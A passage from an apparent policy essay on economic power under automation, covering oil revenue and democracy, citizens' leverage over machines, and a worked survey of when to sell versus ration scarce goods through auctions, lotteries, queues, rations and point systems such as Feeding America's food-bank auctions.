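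Ross reports that Wright and colleagues (2015) likewise found that oil held back democracy between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. They also found that part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become a democracy.

PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse* summarises more recent research on a different problem, which is that datasets of countries include only places that became countries and survived. If oil kept larger neighbours from absorbing some small monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula, the survival of those monarchies would make oil look like a cause of dictatorship even if it had never helped a ruler resist his own people. The objection is strongest for the Gulf, and it does not easily explain why the pattern changed around 1980.

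Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that oil money has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980, but much weaker evidence that it destroys democracies. Some studies in Ross's review find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a few find that it helps only rich democracies with strong institutions. Drago and Laine cite work by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the political harm of oil discoveries. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil.

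That is some comfort for today's rich democracies, but oil is an imperfect guide to AI. Even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and its oil may run out. AI could remove both limits. But competition between AI companies might keep their profits below those of a state oil monopoly, leaving governments less to collect.

The timing of the oil effect raises a problem for public wealth funds. Oil held back democracy only after governments, instead of foreign companies, began to collect most of the money. A government with a large fund, or one that lived on taxes from a few AI companies, might likewise need its citizens less. One remedy would be to pay the fund's returns to citizens first and make the government tax some of the money back. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, which Ross describes, gives this idea some support. Villagers monitored officials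 more closely when the researchers emphasised taxes, but not when they emphasised windfall revenue. However, findings about a village budget may not apply to a national fund.

### Power without work

Trammell and Ho's example of transfers to the elderly shows that payments can continue even when their recipients do not work. Public pensions alone cost the average OECD country about 8 percent of its national income. Pensioners cannot strike, but they can vote, and many politicians are very reluctant to cut their pensions. We can learn much less from this example about what would happen if votes no longer influenced policy.

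Some oil monarchies separate work from benefits even more sharply. In Kuwait, foreigners do most of the work while citizens receive most of the state benefits. The ruling family may value the loyalty of citizens for reasons that have little to do with what citizens produce.

Taxes on the rich may also last without pressure from workers. Trammell and Ho point out that if one rich citizen evades tax, the others in effect organise against him, because their taxes fund the courts that pursue him. Each pays partly because the rest would punish a refusal. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end it. By the same logic, robot owners could agree to do business only with owners who give to the poor, though Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on this.

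Democracies may have time to prepare, too. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to increase inequality and social tension in advanced democracies, but thinks growth and governments' capacity to respond may soften the effects. Alaska's experience suggests that early preparation can help. Its voters protected the fund's principal before most of the oil money arrived, although they did not protect the dividend.

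### Could citizens switch off the machines?

Trammell and Patel argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that the power to destroy might be widespread even if nobody's labour had much value. They mention a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They hope ordinary people will instead have enough power to demand a say in laws and incomes, but not enough to devastate the world. A society would have to create that power on purpose, much as people who stopped doing physical work had to start going to the gym.

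In a thought experiment by Trammell and Ho, each citizen legally owns some productive equipment and has a device that could redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. If a government stopped paying dividends or cancelled an election, people could stop the machines, as workers once went on strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and use it mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

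Switching off machines in protest, like a strike, would work only if enough people joined. Suppose ten million citizens each control an equal share of a country's machines, and the economy normally uses 80 percent of their capacity. If one million people switch off their machines, 90 percent of the capacity remains and output does not fall. If three million do, 70 percent remains and output falls by an eighth. A government that expected trouble could build more spare machines, or machines that citizens could not switch off. People who joined would lose their income from the machines, so they could not hold out for long without savings.

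These switches would be more dangerous than a strike. Trammell and Ho warn that destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if badly designed. A single owner who could shut down a water plant could blackmail a city. Criminals might force people to hand over their switches, and a hostile country that hacked the system could stop the whole economy at once. Switches that only paused machines would do less harm than ones that destroyed them, and hospitals and power grids could be exempt. But each exemption would give the government a part of the economy that citizens could not stop.

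Requiring many people to act together would protect against blackmail by one person. But it would also give a repressive government time to find and arrest the organisers, especially if AI helped it watch everyone's messages. The government would also have to install the switches, or let someone else install them, while citizens still had enough power to insist.

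## When is it better to sell a scarce good, and when to ration it?

However a country shares out its income, it still has to decide who gets the flats above the beach. It can sell them to the highest bidders or ration them. Many economists would sell them and, if the result seemed unfair, give poor people more money. That advice is often right, but it can fail when wealth is unequal and the government can't tell who is in need.

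### What prices do

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody could gather all the knowledge an economy depends on. A shipper knows which steamer will leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will soon be free. Statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

Prices let people act on this knowledge without having to share it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a source has dried up or someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin or switch to substitutes, though few of them know, or need to know, why tin became scarcer.

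Hayek accepted that a single mind with all the facts could in theory reach the same result. But it would still need a number for each resource showing how much people elsewhere give up when someone uses it. A planning agency would therefore have to calculate something like prices, though it would not have to charge them to anyone.

A price also determines who goes without. When the price of tin rises, the first manufacturers to stop buying it are usually those that gain least from it. Pricing is harder to defend among households, because the highest bidder may just be the richest. A society could therefore use prices to allocate tin and electricity while rationing some consumer goods.

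### Could a planner with AI replace prices?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case because it can turn what local people know into data that a head office can use, and process far more data than human managers can. They point to the American retailer Walmart, which began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its system was generating each shop's orders automatically, and managers at headquarters decided what each shop would stock.

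In their model, central control is more efficient if coordination multiplies the value of local managers' efforts by a large enough factor. Suppose a chain has 100 shops, and a manager's extra effort is worth 20 percent as much without headquarters as with it. If headquarters can keep track of only 10 shops, central control is sure to be better if the factor is above about 12. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor above about 1.2 is enough.

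Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also decentralize decisions, because the owner of one restaurant could use it to forecast demand as well as a large chain does. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies. Walmart, for example, plans inside a market, so its sales records show what customers wanted enough to pay for. If everything were free, those records would show only how fast the shelves emptied.

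*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) separates two problems for central planning, computing a plan and getting truthful information. Better algorithms help only with the first. Suppose a planner asks 300 households to rate from 0 to 10 how much they want one of the 100 beach flats. Anyone who wants one has a reason to answer 10, and a faster computer can't tell from these answers who wants one most. An AI might instead infer people's wishes from their messages and travel. But once people knew this, they could search for beach holidays to improve their chances.

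An auction makes exaggeration costly. If the 100 highest bidders get flats and all pay the highest losing bid, every household does best by bidding exactly what a flat is worth to it. A household that values a flat at $2,500 a month can't reduce its rent by bidding less, though it might miss out on a flat. If it bids more, it might win at a rent above $2,500.

Penalties can also discourage lying, but only about things an inspector can check, such as the number of children in a family. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes a simulation in which fines make one pattern of exaggeration unprofitable, but this is not a general test of whether people would tell the truth. The simulated planner does better than two kinds of market, with an average welfare loss of 0.10, against 0.31 for a simple market and 0.27 for a more sophisticated one.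 Fernández Salguero warns, however, that the design favours the planner, which has data on how industries supply one another while the market's firms do not. In a typical simulated world, about 41 percent of industries have no firm at all.

AI may well take over much of the planning that managers do now. It is less likely to find out what people want unless they have a reason to be honest about it. Even a planner who knew everyone's wishes would still have to decide whose mattered most.

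### When needs differ more than incomes

In 1977 Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared selling a good at a market-clearing price with giving everyone the same ration. The test was how close each method came to giving people what they would buy if all incomes were equal. In Weitzman's model, each person buys

purchases = A − B × m × p + n

Here p is the price, m is how much an extra dollar matters to that person, and n is how far their need lies above or below the average. A and B are constants. The average of m is 1, and poorer people have a higher m. If needs are unrelated to income, then

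advantage of selling = Var(n) − B²p² × Var(m)

where Var is the variance. Selling works better when needs differ widely and incomes are fairly equal. Equal rations work better when needs are alike and incomes are unequal.

Suppose four households share 40 units of heating fuel. Two live in draughty houses and need 12 units each, while the other two live in well-insulated houses and need 8 each. At the market-clearing price, the rich households buy 3 units more than they need and the poor ones buy 3 units less.

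| Household | Need | Buys at the market price | Equal ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, draughty house | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| Poor, draughty house | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Rich, insulated house | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Poor, insulated house | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Average squared error | | 9 | 4 |

Rationing comes closer to meeting needs here. If incomes were more equal, so that income differences changed purchases by only 1 unit, the error from selling would drop to 1 and selling would come closer instead.

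A government could apply the test without measuring m by doubling the variance of purchases among people with the same income and subtracting the variance among everyone. In the example, this gives 2 × 4 − 13 = −5, the same as 4 − 9.

The formula includes the price because income affects purchases more when a good is expensive. So if automation made bread almost free and beach flats more expensive, the case for rationing would weaken for bread and strengthen for flats.

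However, Weitzman's test leaves out who receives the money from the sale, which he warned might matter more than anything else. It also counts a rich household's surplus of 3 units as just as bad as a poor household's shortage of 3.

### What a low bid reveals

Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, considers an authority that may have any aim, such as saving lives. The authority can see some facts about people, such as their age, and can learn what they would pay. Selling works well if the people it most wants to reach also tend to bid the most.

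It may be better to ration flu vaccine than to sell it. A bus driver meets far more people than a banker, so vaccinating the driver prevents more infections, but the banker can pay more. The health service can't favour low bidders, because the banker would then bid low. It does better to ignore bids and use a lottery or a rule based on age. It also has to ban resale, or the banker will buy the driver's dose.

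Dworczak's *Inequality and Market Design* applies similar reasoning to inequality. A government has identical homes to hand out. Each applicant has a willingness to pay and a welfare weight, the value the government places on that person having one more dollar. A poor or sick person might have a weight of 3, and a well-off person a weight of 1/3.

The government knows how weights and willingness to pay are related across the population, but it can't observe either for a particular person. It can learn what people would pay by offering homes at a price, but it can't learn their weights by asking, because everyone would claim whichever weight brought the best treatment. So it has to use willingness to pay as a clue to each person's weight. For example, if most people who bid little are poor, a low bid suggests a high weight.

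As in Condorelli's model, the government can't give low bidders a better chance than high bidders. The most it can do for them is to give both the same chance. To find out when that is worthwhile, Dworczak calculates what society gains when a person willing to pay r gets a home, including the effect on what other people pay. Suppose willingness to pay runs evenly from 0 to 1, the average weight is 1, and the government returns all revenue in equal payments. Then

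social value = W(r) + 2r − 1

W(r) is the share of people willing to pay more than r, multiplied by their average weight. These people benefit when the government improves its offer to someone willing to pay r, because they could take that offer themselves, so the government has to charge them less. The rest of the formula, 2r − 1, is the effect on revenue.

If r rises by a small amount, the revenue part rises by twice that amount, and W(r) falls by that amount multiplied by the expected weight of people at r. Social value therefore falls as willingness to pay rises only where the expected weight exceeds 2, which is twice the average. If no group's expected weight exceeds 2, the government should charge everyone a single price. If some group's does, rationing may help, depending on how many homes there are. The best scheme then needs at most two offers: a home for certain at one price, or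 a chance of a home at a lower price.

This condition is hard to meet. Weights average 1, so fewer than half of all people can have a weight above 2. Willingness to pay must also be a good guide to who those people are. If most low bidders are comfortable people who just don't want the homes, the expected weight of low bidders will be too low, however poor the rest of them are.

### Eighty homes for a hundred people

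Suppose 100 people want 80 homes, and their willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 means a rent of $5,000 a month. The market-clearing price is 0.2, or $1,000. The government gives the 25 people who would pay least a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 1/3, so the average weight is 1. It returns the rent in equal payments.

Each scheme's score is the average of people's gains, with each gain multiplied by that person's weight. The table splits each score into gains from the homes and gains from the payments.

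| Scheme | Homes: lowest quarter | Homes: everyone else | Payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell all 80 at 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.270 |
| Free lottery for everyone | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Buy at 0.2 or take a free ticket | 0.034 | 0.107 | 0.137 | 0.278 |

The free lottery does badly because it raises no money and gives some homes to people who hardly want them. The best scheme that fills all 80 homes lets people either buy a home for 0.2 or take a free lottery ticket with about a 37 percent chance of winning one. A person willing to pay 0.316 is indifferent between the two. About 68 people buy, and the other 32 enter the lottery for the remaining 12 homes.

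This scheme scores only 3 percent more than selling all the homes, and it makes about 78 of the 100 people worse off. The 68 buyers pay the same rent as before, but the monthly payment everyone receives falls from $800 to $684. The six or so people who would pay the least for a home also lose, because a chance of getting one is worth less to them than the $116 they give up. If people voted in their own interests, most would vote against the scheme.

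Rationing helps here only because the government insists on filling every home. If it left 20 empty and sold 60 at 0.4, the score would rise to 0.300, since each person would receive $1,200 a month. If there were only 60 homes, selling them all at 0.4 would be best, and a lottery would not help.

Who collects the rent matters even more. If the rent goes to private landlords with a weight of 1/3 instead of to the public, selling the homes scores 0.163, less than the free lottery's 0.200. The case for selling therefore depends heavily on who owns the homes, or on whether the government taxes the rent and shares it.

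### What the government already knows

Governments usually know something about applicants, such as their age or income. In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) add this information to the model and let the goods differ in quality. They find two separate reasons to depart from market prices.

Sometimes the government can identify a group in need by a visible fact but can't send that group cash, perhaps because voters would object. It should then give some of the good away if everyone in the group wants it at least a little. Food aid for poor households fits this case well, since everyone eats and the recipients have similar incomes. But if the government can pay the group cash, giving the good free to all its members is never the best policy. It does better to charge at least the members who want the good most and share out the money.

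The other reason is that bids may reveal need that records don't show. If one family would pay $500,000 for a house and another only $50,000, the second is probably poorer. If tax records show their incomes are the same, the difference in bids is weaker evidence of need, though it may still reflect poor health or bad job prospects. A bid of $1 instead of $10 for a cinema ticket mostly shows that someone isn't interested in the film.

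More concern for the poor does not always mean more rationing. In one example where the government can pay cash to the whole group, the best scheme never hands out more than about 20 percent of the goods at random. This share first rises and then falls as the government's concern shifts towards the people who would pay least. If it cares almost entirely about the poorest, it helps them more by selling to everyone else and sharing the money. Akbarpour and his co-authors conclude that market prices are best in many, perhaps most, settings, even for a government that strongly favours redistribution.

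### Does a good income tax make rationing unnecessary?

One objection to these models is that they take inequality as given, when a government that dislikes inequality could tax high incomes and leave the housing market alone. A theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz (1976) supports this objection for an economy in which people differ only in how much they can earn.

Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, extend the theorem to people who also differ in what they like and need. They show that a well-designed income tax is still enough if three conditions hold:

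- People's tastes don't affect how much an extra dollar is worth to them.
- The government's welfare weights depend only on people's ability to earn, not on their tastes.
- Tastes are unrelated to the ability to earn.

If any one of these fails, intervening in the market for a good can help. Illness, for example, can make the first fail. Two people may have the same low income, but one needs expensive treatment and has almost nothing left after paying for it. An extra dollar is worth more to that person, but the income tax treats them both the same. In the paper's simplified model, the best policy is to sell basic treatment below cost and charge more than cost for anything beyond it. High earners get the cheap basic treatment too, because some of them would stop working if they lost it.

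If either of the other conditions fails, the government can learn something about people's welfare weights from their purchases that it can't learn from their income. It should then tax goods bought mainly by people with low weights and subsidise those bought mainly by people with high weights. If high earners are unusually fond of yachts, for example, a yacht tax can raise money from them without discouraging work the way a higher income tax would.

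The three conditions are so strict that they will rarely hold exactly, but this does not mean that governments should intervene everywhere. Doligalski and colleagues stress that real interventions have costs their model leaves out, and a small departure from the conditions may justify only a small subsidy or tax.

### If nobody earns a wage

Doligalski and colleagues' model includes workers, so applying its results to full automation requires inference. The income tax in the model can't rise too far, because capable people would stop working. If nobody worked, that limit would disappear, and a government could equalise incomes further before it interfered with any market.

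In the simplest version of the model, the subsidy for basic goods is useful only if the economy can't lift everyone above subsistence. A fully automated economy probably could, if the government made the necessary transfers. There would still be some case for subsidies, because illness would leave some people with less to spend on everything else.

A tax office would also lose wages as a clue to who is well off. It would need to know what people own, and assets are often easier to hide than wages. What people buy might then become a more useful clue to their wealth. If people spend hidden fortunes on seafront flats, a tax on those flats would collect some of the money.

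A lottery could also help raise money from a few very rich owners. In a version of the lake example with twelve plots, ten rich households would each pay up to $200,000 for one, while the other ninety, who live on a basic income, would each pay up to $50,000. To sell all twelve at a single price, the government can charge no more than $50,000. It raises $600,000, or $6,000 for each of the 100 households.

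Suppose it instead sells plots for $190,000 and raffles any left over, free, among the households that did not buy. A rich household that waited for the raffle would have only about a 3 percent chance of a plot, so all ten rich households buy. The sale raises $1.9 million, or $19,000 for each household, and two of the ninety poorer households get a free plot.

Even if the government gave the rich households no weight, the others would have a weight of 1.11, well below Dworczak's threshold of 2. That threshold does not apply here, because it assumes that willingness to pay is spread evenly. The raffle is useful mainly because it makes rich buyers pay more for certainty. The government could raise slightly more by selling ten plots at $200,000 and leaving two empty, but then none of the ninety other households would get a plot.

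### If wealth were equal

Equal wealth would remove much of the case for rationing. In Weitzman's model, an extra dollar would matter equally to everyone, so Var(m) would be zero and selling would match needs exactly. In the 80-homes example, everyone would have a weight of 1, so selling would score 0.480, compared with 0.468 for offering a choice between buying and taking a ticket, and 0.400 for the free lottery. Twenty people would still go without a home, but they could have had one for the same rent as everyone else, and each would receive $800 a month.

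Some reasons to ration would remain. Two people with the same savings may value an extra dollar very differently if one of them needs constant care. A health service would still want to vaccinate people with many contacts, whatever they would bid. Some people also object to selling certain goods at all, however equal the buyers are.

Selling can be best even if some inequality of wealth remains. Suppose cash payments reduced inequality enough to bring the lowest quarter's weight down from 3 to 1.9, with everyone else's at 0.7. No group's expected weight would then exceed 2, so in Dworczak's uniform case the government should sell the homes, however many there were. A large enough basic income could therefore make a housing lottery unnecessary, provided the public received the rent rather than a few landlords.

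## How do lotteries, queues, rations and points work?

Bowles (1982) points out in *Delay as a Rationing Device* that whenever the price of a scarce good is below the market-clearing level, someone has to ration it some other way. If the government doesn't choose a method, sellers will, and they may serve their friends first.

| Scheme | What people put in | Who gets the good | How people get round it |
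|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Their name | Whoever the draw picks | Extra entries and resale |
| Queue | Time | Whoever waits long enough | Paying someone else to wait |
| Ration | A coupon that everyone receives | Everyone, up to a limit | Selling coupons |
| Points | Part of a fixed budget | Usually whoever gives up the most points | Guessing what others will bid |

### Lotteries

If 300 households enter a free lottery for the 100 flats above the beach, each has a one-in-three chance of getting a flat, however rich it is and however much it wants one.

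Resale can move flats to people who value them more. If a winner values a flat at $1,200 a month and a loser values it at $2,500, both gain when the winner sublets it to the loser for $2,000 a month. But resale also attracts people who don't want a flat. If all 1,000 households in the town enter hoping to profit, each household's chance of winning drops from 33 percent to 10 percent.

If winners can resell, many flats end up with the rich, as they would in an ordinary sale, but the lottery winners get the money. A poor winner who loves the sea can also keep a flat they could never have afforded to buy. *Luck Out or Outpay?* (Mekonnen, 2026) cites research by Che and colleagues showing that a lottery with resale can do better than a competitive market when budgets limit what people can bid.

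Mekonnen studies a free public lottery that runs alongside a private seller. Suppose one landlord has plenty of homes and no running costs. Of 100 households, 25 value a home at $11,000 a year, 50 at $4,000 and 25 at $1,000. The landlord earns the most by charging $4,000, and 75 households rent.

The government then offers 25 free homes by lottery, hoping to house the 25 households that can't pay. But the 50 households in the middle enter too, since they gained nothing by paying $4,000 for a home worth exactly that to them. The landlord stops trying to rent to them and raises the rent to $7,333. The 25 keenest households still pay, because a one in three chance of a free home is worth no more to them than being sure of a home at that rent.

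The number of households with a home falls from 75 to 50, and households' total gain falls from $175,000 to about $167,000. The 25 keenest households bear the whole loss, while everyone else gains a chance of a free home. The landlord's income also drops, from $300,000 to about $183,000. In the lake example, a raffle also made rich buyers pay more for certainty, but the public received the money.

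This result holds only if the landlord has little competition. With more landlords, each gains less from crowding the lottery, and the effect eventually disappears. It also disappears if people can try the lottery first and rent afterwards. Even with a single landlord, more public homes can lower the rent. For example, if willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 1, giving free homes to a fifth of households cuts the landlord's most profitable rent from 0.5 to 0.4.

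Mekonnen also finds that everyone gains when a private seller enters a market that had only a public lottery, because the people who leave the lottery to buy privately improve the odds for those who stay. However, the model holds the public supply fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where private clinics hire doctors away from public ones.

### Queues

In a queue for a free good, people pay with their time. Barzel (1974), in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*, gave economists an early theory of this, and course notes from Clemson University (2005) sum up the idea by treating standing in line as work that people do to earn the good. Suppose concert tickets are free but would sell for $60, and everyone values an hour at $20. People arrive earlier and earlier until the wait reaches three hours:

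waiting time = market price / value of an hour

If the organiser sold 1,000 tickets, it would collect $60,000. With a queue, the audience gives up 3,000 hours and nobody receives them.

Students at Duke University queue for up to six weeks, camping in tents, to get into the basketball game against the University of North Carolina. The cheapest resale tickets for one of these games cost about $1,650, according to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

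When people have jobs, a queue favours those with low hourly wages. Waiting three hours might cost a cleaner $45 in lost wages and a surgeon $450, so willingness to wait is a rough sign of poverty, though a retired millionaire loses no wages by waiting.

Selling places in the queue could save time for people in a hurry, but many people dislike the idea. In a field experiment described in *A Market for Time* (2003), a stranger offered people in line up to $10 to cut in ahead of them. Most agreed, and more did so when the offer was higher, but only a small minority took the money. Perhaps they read a high offer as a sign of urgency and thought it wrong to profit from that.

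Businesses and public services have fewer scruples about letting people pay for a shorter wait. In *The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues*, Corvalan (2025) works out who gains when a provider adds a paid fast lane to a free queue. Suppose patients at a clinic wait three hours. The clinic opens a $30 fast lane with a one-hour wait, but treats no more patients than before. The wait in the free queue must then rise, say to four hours, or too many people would join it.

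A patient who values an hour at $20 gains by paying $30 for the fast lane, because the two hours it saves compared with the old queue are worth $40. A patient who values an hour at $8 stays in the free queue and waits an hour longer than before.

A patient who values an hour at $12 would pay for the fast lane, yet be worse off than before the clinic opened it. The lane now saves this patient three hours compared with the free queue, worth $36, so paying $30 makes sense. But it saves only two hours compared with the old queue, worth $24. Corvalan concludes that people's use of a fast lane is no evidence that they prefer having one. The model doesn't cover what happens to the money, and if the clinic spent it on another doctor, even people in the free queue might gain.

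The case for selling priority is stronger when the alternative is cutting people off at random. In *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, Wilson (1989) studied contracts that give each customer a place in the order of service. These contracts can achieve most of the efficiency gains of a spot market, where prices follow supply and demand from moment to moment. For example, a household might agree to be among the first to lose power in a shortage in return for a lower electricity bill, while a bakery with full ovens might pay more to be among the last.

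### What would waiting measure if nobody had a job?

Queues can favour people who earn little, because they lose less in wages by waiting. Under full automation, nobody would lose wages by standing in line, and rich and poor alike have 24 hours in a day. In Corvalan's model of a single free queue, where everyone has the same amount of time, the places go to the people who value the service most.

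Waits could become much longer, however. If people without jobs value an hour at $5 instead of $20, the queue for the $60 ticket grows from three hours to twelve. Someone in pain or with a toddler would find twelve hours much harder than a healthy person waiting alone would, so some people who badly wanted the ticket would still go without it.

Rich people could also pay others to wait, or send robots, and the places would go to whoever could afford the most robots. An organiser could require people to wait in person, but then they would have to spend the twelve hours waiting. A lottery avoids this waste of time, so a queue is worth having only if it is important to find the keenest people and there is no less wasteful way to find them.

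A paid fast lane would still divide people by wealth, because Corvalan's result doesn't depend on wages. Thirty dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, even if both have plenty of free time.

### Rations

A ration lets everyone buy a good up to a limit, usually below the market-clearing price. Sah's *Queues, Rations, and Market* (1987) compares tradable rations, non-tradable rations, queues and an ordinary market, assuming a fixed supply.

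Suppose a country has equal numbers of poor, middle-income and rich households, and enough fuel for an average of 10 units each. Fuel costs $1 a unit to produce, but the market-clearing price is $3. At $1, a poor household buys 6 units, a middle-income one buys 11, and a rich one buys as much as it can. The government can therefore limit each household to 13 units, since 6, 11 and 13 average 10. The table shows what a poor household's 6 units cost under each system.

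| System | How it works | Cost of 6 units |
|---|---|---|
| Tradable ration | Buys 10 at $1 and sells 4 at $3 | –$2 |
| Fixed ration | Buys 6 at $1 | $6 |
| Queue | Pays $1 a unit and waits 15 minutes, worth $1 | $12 |
| Market | Buys 6 at $3 | $18 |

With a tradable ration, the household has its fuel and is $2 better off than before. Sah finds the same ranking for poor people in general, as long as they own no part of the fuel companies and would buy less than the average amount at the ration price. The rich do best in an ordinary market if they own more of the fuel than they use, because they collect the profits.

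Allowing trade can hurt the middling households, even though nobody has to trade. Under the fixed ration, they buy 11 units for $11. When rations are tradable, everyone claims the full amount to sell what they don't need, so the government can offer only 10 units each. The middling households then have to buy their eleventh unit for $3, and pay $13 in all.

When trade is banned, the limit of 13 works only because poor households leave 7 units of their allowance unused. If they buy those units for $1 and secretly sell them for $3, people will try to buy an average of 13 units when there are only 10, and the shops will run out. The government then has to lower the limit or catch the sellers. Sah warns that trying to stop trade can harm the poor, who are often the sellers.

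Tradable rations work by making everyone an equal owner of the fuel. The government could get the same result by selling all the fuel for $3 a unit and sharing the profit of $2 a unit equally. Each household would receive $20. The poor household would spend $18 on fuel and keep $2, while the middling one would spend $33, which is $13 more than it received. Either way, the rich can still buy more than anyone else, which may not matter much for fuel but would matter for flu vaccine.

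Fixed rations also work poorly for goods that come in many varieties. During the Second World War, Britain could give everyone a little butter and sugar, but it had many kinds of tinned food and not enough of any one kind to go round. From December 1941, people received points for each four-week period that they could spend on any of these foods, as well as paying the shop's price in money. The Ministry of Food adjusted the number of points needed for each food to keep demand in line with supply. Rich families could not legally buy more points, but poor families might not have enough money to use all of theirs.

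### Dividing things with equal points

Points can also replace money altogether. In a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, everyone receives the same number of points and says what they want, and the organiser finds prices in points at which demand equals supply. Each person then gets the bundle they like best among those their points can buy. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (2013) traces the idea to work by Duncan Foley in 1967 and Hal Varian in 1974.

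Suppose Ana and Ben share one unit of housing and one unit of travel. Ana values all the housing at 3 and all the travel at 1, while Ben values all the housing at 1 and all the travel at 3. If they split both goods equally, each gets a value of 2. If each person instead has 100 points and each good costs 100 points, Ana buys the housing, Ben buys the travel, and each gets a value of 3.

Economists call such a division envy-free, because nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. Ana has as many points as Ben and faces the same prices, so she could have bought his bundle. She chose the bundle she liked best among those she could buy, so she can't prefer his.

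The division also leaves Ana and Ben nothing to gain from swapping. Suppose another division made Ana better off without hurting Ben. Her new bundle must cost more than 100 points, or she would have bought it already. Ben's must cost at least 100, or he could have found something better with the points left over. Together the two bundles would cost more than 200 points, which is impossible because all the housing and travel cost exactly 200.

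Equal points help less when people want the same things. Suppose Ben values housing at 2 and travel at 1. The price of housing rises to about 133 points and the price of travel falls to about 67. Ana buys three quarters of the housing, worth 2.25 to her, while Ben buys the rest and all the travel, worth 1.5 to him. An equal split would have given them 2 and 1.5, so Ana gains a little and Ben gains nothing. Neither can do worse than with an equal split, because each can always buy half of everything with their 100 points.

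The method also does not account for differences in need. A wheelchair user who needs a larger flat gets the same 100 points as everyone else. An organiser can give that person more points, but must then decide how many, and people with fewer points may envy those with more.

### How food banks bid for food

Feeding America, a charity, distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States. Until 2005 it allocated the food through a queue. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped to design the queue's replacement, describes the old system in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017). A food bank's place depended on how many poor people lived in its area and how much food it had already received. When it reached the front, it had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and it lost its place either way.

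The charity knew little about what each food bank had in stock, because the food banks got most of their food from other donors. Idaho's food bank was once offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them.

Letting every food bank choose freely would not have solved the problem. A 2015 draft of Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* explains that everyone will ask for an item unless doing so reduces their chance of getting something else. Using real money would have created that trade-off, but food banks in the poorest areas may find it hardest to raise funds.

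Feeding America invented a currency called shares, and gives more of them to food banks with more poor people in their area. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder gets each load. Every night, the charity redistributes the spent shares according to need. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly for part of a load. Food banks can also bid negative amounts, which means they receive shares for taking unwanted food.

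From 2005 to 2011, a food bank could get 49 pounds of fresh produce for the same bid as one pound of cereal, because many food banks already had plenty of vegetables. Those with good local donors bid for small amounts of cereal and pasta, while the others got large amounts of the foods that went for lower bids.

Some well-supplied food banks saved most of their shares, so the others could get food for fewer shares. Feeding America stops giving shares to any food bank that has saved 200,000, since it evidently doesn't need them.

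In the published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or $115 million a year. Small food banks obtained 72 percent more pounds of food per client than large ones. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, although the 2015 draft notes that the increase could have many causes.

Altmann's *Choice by Design* uses bids from 2014 to 2017 and reaches an even more favourable result than Prendergast's. Compared with a simulation of the old queue, the auctions bring a gain equivalent to 32.7 percent more food and leave 87.9 percent of food banks better off. These figures depend on a model that infers each food bank's stocks from its bids.

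Altmann also finds that the queue encouraged hoarding. Food banks were about three times as willing to accept any load offered, because they didn't know when the next would come. About half the improvement comes from offering many loads at once, so that food banks can compare them, and about a third from letting food banks show how strongly they want each load. A charity that didn't want auctions could still offer many loads at once.

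The system is still used every day, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares.

The system also won over some sceptics. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in Michigan and helped to design it, told Prendergast at the start, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the system's keenest users. The designers set up a committee to hear complaints of unfairness, but no food bank had submitted one by the time of Prendergast's 2017 article.

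Households might find such a system harder to use. Prendergast thinks it works for food banks partly because food arrives constantly and they expect to bid for years. A food bank that loses today can bid again tomorrow, but a family may look for a flat only once in ten years. Food banks also have little reason to sell their shares for cash. Some families would want to sell their points, so an organiser would have to ban such sales, as with personal stakes in capital.

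### How students get their courses

Business schools have long used points to allocate places on courses, and students have had to learn to bid strategically. At the Wharton School, students used to bid tokens. A student who expected little demand for a course could bid low and save tokens for another. If the guess was wrong, the student did not get a place, and several bad guesses could leave someone with plenty of tokens and no courses.

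A market with equal incomes avoids the guessing, but because places on a course can't be divided, there may be no price that works. If two students each have 5,000 tokens and both want the last place above all else, no price gives it to just one of them, since both can buy it at 5,000 or less and neither can at anything higher. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2011) solves this by making budgets slightly unequal. If one student has 5,010 tokens instead, only that student can buy the place at a price of 5,005.

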